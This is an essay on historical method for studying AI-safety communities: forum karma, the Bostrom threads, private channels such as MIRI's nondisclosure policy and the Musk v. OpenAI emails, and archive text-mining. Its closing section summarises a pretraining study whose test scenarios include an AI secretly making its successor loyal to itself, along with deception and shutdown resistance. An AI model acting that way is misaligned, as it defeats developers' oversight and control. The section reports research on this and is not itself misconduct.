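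Agreement scores can also mislead when few people vote. Comments don't start with an agreement vote from their author, so if two people argue, each marks the other's comments as wrong, and nobody else votes, all those comments have negative scores. A user in the *EA Forum feature suggestion thread* complained that this looks like a consensus against both of them. The EA Forum later combined agreement votes with a set of reaction icons, as *Forum feature update* explains, but at first only on new posts. Agreement scores from before and after that change aren't equivalent.

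### Comparing scores from different years

Several changes make it unsafe to compare an old post's score with a recent one.

| What changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Number of readers | Posts from busier years had more possible voters |
| Vote weights | Every vote on the EA Forum counted as 1 until late 2018, and LessWrong's normal votes could count as 3 until February 2020 |
| Imports | Posts that LessWrong copied from Overcoming Bias arrived without votes from their first readers |
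| Place on the front page | Since 2022 the EA Forum has moved selected older posts back to the top, where more people see them |
| Late votes | People can vote on a post years after its publication |

LessWrong's old scoring rules also affect current votes. The original site gave authors ten points for each upvote on a post in its main section and one for each upvote on anything else. The new site kept those points, so people who wrote main posts before 2017 have stronger votes today.

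*Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* tries to correct for some of this on the EA Forum, using posts from 2014 to March 2021. Average karma rose steadily, with a sharp jump around December 2018, and then levelled off. The analysis divides each post's score by the average for posts from the same month:

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{S}{\bar{S}_{\text{month}}}$$

By this measure the best-received post is from 2014, though most of the top 15 are still from 2020 and 2021. The correction treats every vote as if someone had cast it in the month of publication. One commenter remembered that their 2015 post had about 10 karma for most of its life, then rose gradually to 59 after the weights changed and others linked to it. The adjusted figure makes the post look like a success in 2015, when few people voted for it.

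Average karma is also a poor guide to readership. *The Decline of Discussion* found that the number of posts in LessWrong's discussion section and their total karma had both fallen since 2011, while the average karma per post had stayed about the same. The most likely explanation is that readers and posts declined together.

A snapshot is better than any correction, because it can preserve the score at the time. One EA Forum post from 2014 had 70 karma from 69 votes in 2019, and later had 179 from 125. If nobody had changed an earlier vote, the 56 later votes added an average of

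$$\frac{179 - 70}{125 - 69} \approx 1.9$$

points each, against about one point per vote before. More than half of the post's karma therefore came at least four years after it appeared. Even the 2019 figure may include votes from several years, so a historian studying its reception in 2014 needs a snapshot from that year. If there isn't one, a comment may mention the score in passing.

Karma can also be compared with later judgements. In the EA Forum's Decade Review, users gave older posts between −9 and 9 points according to how valuable they had found them. *Improving Karma* reports a correlation of 0.47 between the resulting ranking and karma adjusted for inflation. Karma therefore accounts for about 22% of the variation in the ranking, which makes it only weak evidence of what users later valued.

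### Whether voters follow one another

Voters usually see the current score before they vote, and it may influence them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) on a social news site where users could vote comments up or down. Over five months they randomly gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest of the 101,281 comments alone. The first person to see a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. An added downvote had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. The effect varied by subject, with herding on politics but not on information technology.

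This result is a reason to worry about automatic votes, although it comes from a site other than LessWrong. If LessWrong's readers behave the same way, a well-known author's post benefits twice from its opening 9 points, first directly and then through the votes those points attract.

Some LessWrong users say they do the opposite. In the discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01*, one user described voting to move a comment towards the score they thought it deserved. If two comments each deserved 10 and one had 18, they might give that one a strong downvote, even though they liked it. Another user defended the habit because it stops a score from just measuring how many people read something. But it also hides approval, because if everyone thinks a post deserves 20 and it already has 20, the next hundred satisfied readers won't vote.

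Herding and voting towards a target can happen on the same page, and a historian can't tell from the final score which had more effect. Small differences between scores therefore mean little.

### The Bostrom threads of January 2023

In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, and EA Forum users argued about both texts for weeks. The EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page collects ten posts. Banu (2023), *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, has the highest score. The figures below are from December 2025.

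| Post | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Habiba Banu's personal response | 231 | 53 |
| "My Thoughts on Bostrom's 'Apology for an Old Email'" | 156 | 35 |
| "Does EA understand how to apologize for things?" | 151 | 48 |
| "Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI" | 97 | 94 |
| The moderators' discussion thread | 79 | 211 |
| "Some reasons to uphold norms that are common in other communities" | 29 | 2 |
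| A link to the apology, with the poster's criticisms | 15 | 96 |
| "Do better, please ..." | 14 | 67 |
| The Centre for Effective Altruism's statement | 12 | 155 |
| "Criticizing Bostrom Stifles Honest Discussions and Encourages More Attacks" | −2 | 0 |

Posts had no agreement vote, so some of the upvotes in this table may have come from people who thought the case for Bostrom's resignation deserved a hearing but didn't necessarily agree with it. The table therefore doesn't show that 97 people wanted him to resign. One EA Forum user said in another discussion that they often upvote posts they disagree with, and downvote only what they think nobody should have written. Another said that their karma and agreement votes nearly always match.

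Low scores are just as ambiguous. The Centre for Effective Altruism's statement condemning the email has only 12 points, but that doesn't mean users approved of the email. Several commenters in the discussion thread thought the statement put public relations ahead of honesty, while another liked it and thought it had kept journalists away. One reader of the post that linked to the apology shared the poster's disappointment but said they would have upvoted the post if not for how it treated a paragraph about the causes of group differences.

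High scores didn't all go to one side. While the call for resignation was collecting upvotes, the user who wrote the top comment in the discussion thread called the email needlessly offensive, but also gave context that another user saw as a reason for a milder response.

Even if every supporter had the maximum vote of 16, Banu's post needed at least 15 upvotes to reach 231, and the true number is probably much higher. Her post was also much better received than the Centre's statement, by a margin too large for a few strong votes to explain. But the December 2025 scores may include almost three years of later votes, so a snapshot from January 2023 would be better evidence of the first reaction.

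The posts also had different chances of being seen. The moderators opened the discussion thread because the subject was swamping the forum, and they marked all other posts about it as "Personal Blog". Most users would no longer see those posts on the front page unless they had chosen to. Earlier posts therefore had an advantage over later ones, whatever they argued.

### Who the new voters were

In the same announcement, the moderators reported that many people had created accounts in the previous week to vote and comment. They added that people who feel strongly about "human biodiversity", a label for the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, sometimes organise to vote on sites that discuss it. They warned that the votes might not represent the views of the forum's usual users.

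The influx therefore consisted of new accounts. The moderators suspected that some belonged to campaigners, but they didn't say how many accounts there were, who owned them, or how they had voted. A historian can't conclude from their warning that believers in human biodiversity flooded the forum.

The vote weights limit what such accounts could do. An account with no karma has a weight of 1 even for a strong vote, so it takes eight new accounts to cancel one strong vote from a user with 5,000 karma. Fifty-four new accounts could have pulled a post down from 151 to 97, though one person can run several accounts. The EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* records a six-month ban for a user who seems to have controlled four of the accounts voting on his own post.

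Readers of these threads can see who commented and usually when each account joined, so researchers could set aside comments from accounts created that January and check whether the balance of opinion changes. Only the forum's staff could do the same for votes, because readers can't see who cast them.

### What comments add, and who is missing from them

Comments give the reasons that votes leave out. They show that some critics of the Centre's statement objected to what they saw as a lack of honesty, not to its condemnation of the email. Comments also record scores that have since changed. One commenter in the discussion thread noted that their comment's agreement score had been about −10 "for a time".

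The number of comments measures activity, not opinion or even interest in the subject. About 20 of the 211 comments in the discussion thread are about whether LessWrong's users hero-worship Yudkowsky, and a few people wrote many of those. As on a mailing list, it is better to count the writers and to read their comments to check whether they are about Bostrom.

People who find a subject painful are the most likely to be missing from the comments. When one user suggested that upset readers should wait at least a couple of hours before commenting, another objected that some of them might never come back, which would leave the discussion to people who felt less strongly. Others stay away because they fear the reaction. The writer of the top comment apologised for being anonymous and didn't want to become "a minor character" in the controversy. On LessWrong, one user said that seeing a negative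 agreement score beside their comment made them want to stop commenting.

Claims about what readers thought are weak evidence when they come from other people and the readers themselves left no record. When one user asked everyone to consider how black members of the movement must feel, another replied that those members should speak for themselves and called it patronising when others spoke for them. Neither comment shows how most black members felt.

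Banu wrote that she had almost never posted on the forum and found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard, so she didn't plan to take much part in the comments. Her post was a lightly edited copy of her Twitter thread. If she had published it only on Twitter, the forum's record wouldn't include the highest-scoring response.

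## Accounting for discussion that moved to private channels

Banu's thread was public, so a historian could have found it on Twitter. But since about 2010, people in AI safety have also held many discussions on closed mailing lists, in shared documents and chat groups, and inside companies. Historians usually learn of these only when a participant mentions them in public.

### The decision theory list

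By April 2010 a small group was using a private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop, to discuss how an ideal agent should make choices. That month Gary Drescher sent it a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor". A predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second one, which holds $1,000. An agent with enough computing power can simulate the predictor to work out what the predictor did, and so sees no reason to leave the second box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty, while an agent too weak to run the simulation can do better.

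The puzzle became public thirteen months later, when Slepnev (2011) posted it on LessWrong, with Drescher's permission, as *Example decision theory problem*. Drescher then commented that he had distilled it from similar problems that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. A historian who read only the post, without the comments, would date the idea a year too late and give Drescher too much credit.

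Another idea took longer to become public. According to Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai proposed UDT2, a revision of his own decision theory, on the private list in 2011, and Slepnev described it publicly in September 2013, 20 to 32 months later. The evidence for the 2011 date is a public comment from 2016 in which Dai mentions his old email, so until someone opens the list's archive, his claim to priority depends on his own account.

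Rice's timeline sums up the period from 2012 as "stagnation?", and the question mark is sensible because public posts would also have declined if people had continued the work on the private list. But in 2011 a member called the list "barely active", with gaps of weeks or a month between emails, so it probably contained little discussion. Around the same time, a LessWrong user who had gone quiet on these subjects gave several reasons that monthly post counts could not distinguish: the private list had split people's attention, the moderators' treatment of Roko had made the discussion feel like work, and the user had been busy studying biology and German.

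### Shared documents and chat groups

Some time after the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, a user asked there, *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* Private drafts about AI safety were attracting people who almost never wrote on public forums, and often had ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. At that rate, 20 private drafts with 80 comments each would have twice as many comments in total as 100 public posts with 8 each.

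The people who replied gave these reasons for preferring private documents:

- Some information was hazardous or semi-secret, and people who represented an organisation had its reputation to protect.
- They could be wrong without much cost. One commenter said that polishing a public comment took three to five times as long.
- They could choose their critics, who would expect the author to take their objections seriously.
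- Hostile readers couldn't quote them. One writer preferred to make mistakes where nobody would take screenshots, because people had published harsh criticism of offhand remarks before.
- The software let them comment on a particular line.

The person who had asked the question felt the opposite. Commenting on private drafts made them anxious, because a poor remark might mean no more invitations. They had got access to a couple of important drafts only because they heard about them by accident and asked, and those drafts were still unpublished.

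Access therefore depended partly on who knew whom, and people without it had only the public forums. A sample of public posts will give too much weight to their views and too little to those of people at the main organisations. A published post can also look as though nobody objected to it, because objections the author rejected stay in the private draft, and those the author accepted lead to changes before anyone outside sees the text.

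One person who read a small sample of private documents on AI governance found that the governance researchers seemed to assume a reasonable investment in technical work would make advanced AI both safe and competitive. The reader found this worrying because technical researchers were publicly discussing whether any feasible investment would be enough. The reader did not quote the documents, which was considerate but leaves historians unable to check the account.

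Private chat messages sometimes become public when people repost their own. *Eli's shortform feed* includes a reply Eli wrote in a private Slack group after someone credited Sam Altman with putting effective altruists on OpenAI's board. The other person's argument appears only in Eli's summary.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Those results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to worries about openness. A note in the post says that several staff wrote it and that Soares's name means he endorses it, so a historian can't assume he wrote every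 sentence.

The main worry was that research meant to clear up confusion about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares thought it would be safe to publish something like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. He contrasted it with probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, though nobody could have predicted where it would lead. He thought it very hard to know beforehand which kind of idea MIRI would find.

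Another of his reasons was that researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether these would be safe to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Half-formed ideas also took time to explain, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from them.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, collaborate, get feedback and raise money. The post ends by inviting people to join MIRI, so he had a reason to make the secret research sound promising. He had no such reason to exaggerate the policy's drawbacks, so his account of them is more trustworthy.

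The policy also changed what MIRI seemed to be working on. The new research involved building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and Soares said MIRI wouldn't share the technical details soon. Some theoretical work continued in public. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a notice on LessWrong, names two mathematical projects, Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesianism, as the most interesting research MIRI had written up publicly that year. A historian who relied on publications could easily conclude that MIRI had been working almost entirely on theory.

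By then the software research was in trouble, and MIRI described this in different ways. The mildest description is in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which reports "less concrete progress than we expected". The opening of MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) refers to "limited progress". Soares's phrase, "largely failed", is much blunter, though he explained that he meant he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main effort.

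These statements record the end of MIRI's main effort on the research, but none withdraws the policy. Commenting on the institute's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee wrote that it had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago". The employee thought people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and said that fear wasn't why it didn't publish full lists of its work and spending. A historian can date the retreat from the research to December 2020, but shouldn't use that date for the end of the secrecy.

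Public silence can also have more ordinary causes. When someone on the EA Forum asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that 2024 had "looked quieter, from the outside" largely because staff were busy with the move from research to communications and policy.

### Comparing private documents with public statements

When a private document comes out, a historian can use it to test how well the writer's public statements reflected their views. The texts being compared should be about the same question and as close in date as possible, since people change their minds.

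| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The texts agree | The person's public statements on this subject are a fair guide |
| The private text is blunter | The person softened the public one for its readers |
| They contradict each other | One is insincere, or the person changed their mind in between |
| Only the private text raises the subject | The person was keeping it quiet, or thought it didn't matter to the public |

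A private message can also be insincere, since its writer may be trying to persuade, flatter or frighten the recipient, so it needs the same checks as a forum post.

*Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* is unusually well suited to comparing a private draft with its published version. Altman, who runs OpenAI, had shared a draft of the company statement, and one commenter later printed passages from it beside the comments and the published text. But the commenter redacted some of the draft at Altman's request. The missing passages may be the ones most likely to embarrass him, so the comparison could make the draft and the final text look more alike than they were.

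### The emails in Musk's case against OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued it, accusing Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. The dispute made many private messages public, in several batches.

| Batch | Who chose it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI | To show that Musk had supported raising far more money |
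| Court filings, 2024 | Lawyers in the case | To support legal arguments |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | To oppose Musk's attempt to block its conversion to a for-profit company |
| Trial, April and May 2026 | Lawyers for both sides | To persuade a jury |

Fortune (2024) reports that the first batch of emails OpenAI published included one in which Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In its second blog post, summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails*, OpenAI argued that in 2017 he had wanted a for-profit company with himself as chief executive. Even if the emails are genuine, they may give a one-sided picture, because OpenAI chose them while defending itself.

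Sources disagree even on simple facts, such as who funded OpenAI's early nonprofit. KTVU's *Live updates* describes it as funded primarily by Musk. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, which would put his share below a third. Both could be right if his money came early, and dated financial records would settle the question better than emails.

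A LessWrong user gathered many of the messages into one page, *OpenAI Email Archives*. The transcript was unchecked and accidentally left out an email with an unusual thread structure, so quotations should come from the court's copy. One commenter, who had also read leaked emails from similar circles, noticed that the records contained no careful discussion of how the founders' plans would lead to good outcomes, and concluded that no such discussion took place. Another reader called this overstated, pointing out that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him.

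The second reader was right to object. Suppose 3% of the founders' emails were about safety strategy and someone published 50 emails at random. The chance that none of the 50 would mention it is

$$0.97^{50} \approx 22\%$$

Lawyers look for messages about money, control and promises rather than choosing at random, so a selection with nothing about safety strategy is even weaker evidence that nobody discussed it. In-person conversations wouldn't be included at all.

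The exhibits from the *Musk v. Altman* trial are harder to cherry-pick than a blog post, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other and show the jury what its opponent left out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted hundreds of pieces of evidence over three weeks. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists emails going back to 2015, along with photos and corporate documents.

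In one of those early emails, on 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. When OpenAI launched that December, it told the public that it wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, free from the need to make money. The two statements don't conflict, but the email adds a competitive motive. They were made more than six months apart, so the plan may have changed.

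Tech Emails, an online index of such documents, lists an undated text in which Altman asks Shivon Zilis whether it would be a good idea to tweet "something nice about Elon". If he did post praise soon afterwards, a historian should treat it as diplomacy. The index also includes Musk's December 2018 claim that the probability of OpenAI being relevant was 0%. Like Yudkowsky's "0%", this was not a literal forecast, even though Musk made it privately.

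The trial also brought out Brockman's private journal. In it, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit (Dorothy Atkins, 2026, *What Will Take Me To $1B?*). Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep it one (Xu Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The journal is good evidence that he was thinking about becoming rich, since he had no reader to impress. It doesn't show that he had been lying to Musk, because people can describe a plan sincerely and doubt it within a week. His testimony came years later, when he was a defendant, so what he wrote to Musk at the time is better evidence of what he promised.

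The case raised the question of whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had then violated it (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May the jury, which had only an advisory role, found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict therefore can't be cited as a finding on whether the founders kept their word.

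### Records requests, leaks and deposited papers

Most private discussions never lead to a lawsuit, but historians can request some records under freedom of information laws, which mainly cover public bodies. In the United States, a request can produce a company's letters to a federal agency but not its internal emails. Britain's law also covers universities, so a historian could ask Oxford for records of the Future of Humanity Institute. These requests tend to produce formal correspondence, partly because officials can withhold some material and partly because people who know the rules make their frank remarks by telephone.

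Leaks can include frank remarks, but the leaker usually has a grievance or a cause and picks messages that serve it. A historian should ask for the whole thread, with headers, and find out who else received it.

Papers donated to a library are usually fuller and better organised, but the owner or their family may have removed embarrassing items first and may close the rest for decades. Such donations also come disproportionately from people who expected historians to be interested in them. More's copy of the early Extropians messages would be an obvious candidate for donation if the promise of privacy could be dealt with.

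### What disappearing messages will cost

The early Extropians list was private, but every subscriber received a copy of each email. If 100 people receive a message and each independently has a 3% chance of still having it decades later, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 95%. A shared document may exist only in its owner's account, and its comments can be lost if the account is deleted. On a messaging app such as Signal, users can set messages to delete themselves from everyone's phone, leaving only screenshots of remarks that shocked or amused someone.

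Company rules on deleting old email do similar damage. If OpenAI's founders had deleted their emails after five years, those from 2015 would have been gone by the end of 2020, more than three years before the first batch was published. American courts expect people who foresee a lawsuit to keep relevant records, so the emails that survived such rules would be mostly about disputes.

Soares argued that secrecy left MIRI free to decide later what to release, when it would understand the risks better. That works only if somebody keeps the files. An organisation in this position could give a library a sealed copy, to be opened only after a set date, and publish a list of its contents. If even the titles are too sensitive, it could publish a hash of each file so that anyone could later check whether the files had changed.

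## Searching, counting and training models on collected archives

Reading all 256,000 messages in the Extropians explorer at one a minute would take about two years of full-time work, so historians of the public record need software for searching and counting. Researchers have also begun to test whether writing about dangerous AI changes the AI models trained on it.

### The main collections

| Collection | Size | Contents | Date | Licence |
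|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research dataset | 14,271 documents, about 472 MB | Papers, blogs, video transcripts and selected forum posts | Begun in 2022 | MIT |
| LessWrong and EA Forum data interfaces | Grows daily | Posts, comments, tags and user pages | Live | None stated for the texts |
| Extropians explorer | About 130,000 messages at first, now 256,000 | The old list and extropy-chat | March 2026 | None stated |

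Kirchner, Smith and colleagues published the first version of the alignment research dataset in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). Volunteers at StampyAI, who also run a site answering questions about AI safety, now maintain it. The size in the table comes from the dataset's description, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. The MIT licence lets anyone reuse the collection, but the volunteers can't give away rights that belong to the people who wrote the posts.

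StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is large but incomplete. According to StampyAI's documentation, the software selects forum posts by tag, so it can miss a post about AI that nobody tagged. Researchers also can't use the dataset to measure what share of LessWrong posts were about AI, because it leaves out most posts on other subjects. It includes the number of comments on each post but not their text. In August 2024 its newest files were about nine months old, so a drop in posts after 2023 may only mean that volunteers hadn't updated it.

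Anyone who needs the comments can get them from the forums. LessWrong offers most of its pages in Markdown, a plain-text format that is easier to process than a web page, and returns up to 100 items per list. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* explains how to request particular fields from either site's database, such as a post's date and score. In *Database dumps of the EA Forum*, one user reports downloading every post and comment from both forums, and another recommends a separate address that the EA Forum keeps for automated requests. The forum software has rejected requests that skip more than 2,000 results, so a full download has to go through the posts by date. These interfaces return the current text and score, so interpreting the data requires knowing when it was downloaded.

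The Extropians explorer is easier to use. Readers can browse it by author, thread or subject, and a box beside each old link leads to the Wayback Machine. It has a glossary for abbreviations such as GMI, "guaranteed minimal income". It assigns subject tags by keyword, so it misses messages that discuss a subject in other words.

### Turning web pages into a corpus

In 2021, Ngo offered to pay for a copy of the SL4 archive in a single file, and another LessWrong user wrote a short program to make one. The program collected the messages' URLs from the archive's date index, downloaded each page and joined them into a 128 MiB web page, which crashed Firefox and made Chromium very slow.

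The text was also full of stray characters because the program had saved the computer's printed representation of each page instead of the text itself. A line break appeared as a backslash followed by "n", and some apostrophes had a backslash in front of them. A search for "can't" would miss some uses, and a simple word counter might read "AI" at the start of a line as "nAI". The user soon found the mistake, one missing command. Even the corrected program would stop at any page that didn't use the modern text encoding it assumed, a real risk with emails from 2000.

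Someone else suggested a script that turns hypermail pages back into a mailbox file, which keeps each email separate. From there, a historian can build the corpus in six steps:

1. Download everything and keep an untouched copy, so that later mistakes are reversible.
2. Strip the page furniture, meaning menus, buttons and links. Hypermail pages also name the senders of neighbouring messages, so a search for "Finney" in the raw pages finds many emails that he neither wrote nor received.
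3. Move quoted text and signatures into separate fields. Yudkowsky's signature contained his institute's web address, so a count of that address would mostly measure how often he posted.
4. Merge duplicates by message identifier, or by sender, time and text if there isn't one. Keep a list of the merged copies, since small differences between them may matter.
5. Repair dates, but store the original date beside the corrected one.
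6. Link handles that belong to the same person, with the evidence for each link.

The last step can expose people. The user who downloaded both forums then tried to link alternate accounts, and language models have made such matching much easier. A published corpus should include only links between accounts that the writers have made public themselves.

Merging archives is also difficult because the same post can appear in more than one. Halfway through adding Paul Christiano's blog to the alignment research dataset, its makers discovered that they already had his posts from the Alignment Forum. A program that compared only web addresses would have kept both copies. StampyAI's software skips items it has already processed. This prevents some duplicates, but if an author later edits a post, the dataset may keep the old version.

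### Counting one phrase five times

Suppose a subscriber uses the phrase "seed AI" once, and four others quote the sentence in their replies without using the phrase themselves.

| What the program counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Occurrences of the phrase | 5 |
| Messages that contain it | 5 |
| People who sent those messages | 5 |
| Occurrences outside quoted text | 1 |

Counting people instead of messages doesn't help here, though it usually helps with prolific posters. A historian who trusted any of the first three rows could report that the phrase had spread to five people within a day or two, even though the four people who replied might all have been asking what it meant.

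Quotation can also create a false trend when people change venues. If members of a mailing list use a phrase 100 times a month and others quote each use 1.5 times on average, a program counts it 250 times. If the same people move to a forum, where threading makes long quotations unnecessary, and others quote each use only 0.2 times, the program counts it 120 times. The count falls by about half, although people use the phrase as often as before.

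Deleting all quoted text can make a phrase seem newer than it is. If the original message is missing, the earliest surviving use may be in a reply's quotation. Treating quotations as the replier's own words credits the wrong person. Keeping quotations in a separate field avoids both mistakes, but some subscribers quoted without adding ">" to each line, so someone still has to read the first few uses.

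A claim about when a phrase was first used depends on a single message, so one wrong date can make the claim false. For example, going by the 1996 header on the email in the August 2000 folder would date any phrase in that email four years too early.

Claims about how widely a subject spread also depend on the total number of messages. The Extropians list averaged roughly 1,500 messages a month and its successor about 860. If a subject was mentioned 30 times a month on the first list and 20 times a month on the second, the raw count would fall by a third, but the rate would rise from 20 to about 23 mentions per thousand messages.

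### A decline that came from old reading lists

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues nearly reported a false decline in alignment research on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before or alongside publication. They found rapid growth on the Alignment Forum from 2012 to 2022, but the number of papers they had collected from arXiv seemed to fall in the last years of that period. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, their summary on LessWrong, they explain that they had started from bibliographies compiled in 2020 or earlier, to which nobody had added the newer papers.

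To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish alignment papers from papers that alignment papers merely cited. They ran it on arXiv's whole artificial intelligence category and kept everything that scored above 75%, a threshold they chose partly by skimming the results. Adding these papers changed the trend from a decline to a rapid rise.

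They were clearly right that the decline was false, but the size of the rise is less certain. If 1% of unrelated papers pass the threshold and the category grows from 5,000 papers a year to 20,000, the number of false matches rises from about 50 to about 200 even if alignment research hasn't grown. A historian who wanted to cite the growth rate would need to check a random sample of the accepted papers from each year.

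The team also found that a few people wrote a large share of the articles. This was most pronounced in the research they called "alignment foundations", which included most of the early work, appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum and had little connection with more applied research. This finding too is limited by the method, because counting articles favours people who publish many short posts over someone who spends three years on one paper.

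### What maps and clusters can show

The team sorted its articles with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and texts with similar wording and subjects get similar lists. A model called SPECTER turned each article's title and abstract into 768 numbers. Since 768 dimensions can't be drawn, the team used a program called UMAP to place the articles on a flat map, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. The Extropians explorer does the same with emails and also has a three-dimensional version.

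To find groups, the team used a method called k-means. The researcher chooses a number of groups, $k$, and the program looks for the grouping that makes this sum as small as it can:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is a group, $x$ is the embedding of an article in it, and $\mu_j$ is the average of the group's embeddings. The program assigns each article to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats. More groups always allow a smaller sum, so the team chose five, the point after which adding another group helped only slightly. They skimmed the articles in each group and named the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

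The method will produce five groups from any collection if someone asks for five, even if there are no real divisions. The researchers also named the groups themselves. These results aren't enough to show that the field had five schools in 2022, but they are a good reason to check whether people in different groups cited one another.

The team found its groups using all 768 numbers, although one reader worried that it had used the flat map, where UMAP had already discarded information. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) tested the same two programs on neuroscience papers by predicting each paper's subfield from its nearest neighbours. The predictions were less accurate on the flat map, but the map kept the overall arrangement of subjects. A flat map may well distort emails full of jokes and half-finished arguments more than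 it distorts scientific abstracts.

Embeddings can also group texts by style rather than subject. The team acknowledged that formatting differences between forum posts and papers had affected the embeddings, and a reader noticed that one direction on the map mostly separated academic writing from blog writing. On a map of a mailing list, a reply may appear beside the message it answers only because the reply quotes that message.

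Maps that place similar messages close together are most useful for finding related material. Someone who knows one 1998 message about confining an AI can look at its neighbours and may find others that never use the word "box". But closeness doesn't show agreement, because a proposal and its refutation share much of their vocabulary. It doesn't show influence either, since two people can write similar messages without having read each other.

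### Checking a language model's summary

A language model can process a whole archive and summarize what people thought about a topic such as nanotechnology. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database made this way. One reader objected that its category for attacks on models lumped together several quite different methods. Even accurate sorting could hide distinctions that a historian needs.

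A summary is easier to check if the model has to give a message identifier and an exact quotation for every claim. An ordinary program can then confirm that the quotation exists, that the named person sent the message, and that the words aren't from a passage the sender was quoting. This catches invented quotations with little effort. A person still has to read the thread, because the program can't detect whether a writer was joking.

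It is harder to find out what the model missed. A researcher can draw 200 messages at random from those it judged irrelevant and read them all. If none is relevant, the true share of missed messages is probably below about

$$\frac{3}{200} = 1.5\%$$

Because 1.5% of 125,000 messages is 1,875, the check supports a claim that the subject was rare, but not a claim that nobody mentioned it.

A model's training data usually includes other text about famous people and disputes. If its summary of the archive states that Yudkowsky feared AI in 1999, that claim may come from text about his later views. A simple test is to replace the names with numbers and run the summary again, though a distinctive writer may still be recognisable.

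### Whether writing about misaligned AI changes models

Some people worry that writing about AI also influences the models trained on it. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge quantity of text (pretraining), then teach it to follow instructions and behave well (post-training). If the pretraining text is full of AIs that deceive people and resist shutdown, the model may learn to expect this of AIs, including itself. This idea is usually called self-fulfilling misalignment.

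In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested it by training models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, which made them far smaller than leading commercial systems. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and fiction about hostile non-human minds. Two more trained on ordinary text plus a small share of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

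The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in most of the questions, but the researchers held back a second set of questions, taken from textbooks.

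| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't. With two choices, random guessing would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. Each model required about 20,000 hours of computing on a powerful chip, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and couldn't measure how much the scores would vary by chance.

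After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

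The experiment is weak evidence about AI safety forums in particular. The filter flagged more than 9% of the original pretraining text, including science fiction and news, so the improvement from 45% to 31% could have come from removing any of it. The added bad examples totaled about 5.5 billion tokens. At four characters a token, the whole alignment research dataset has about 118 million tokens, roughly a fiftieth as many. Included once, it would make up about 0.02% of the training text, though popular posts probably appear more than once.

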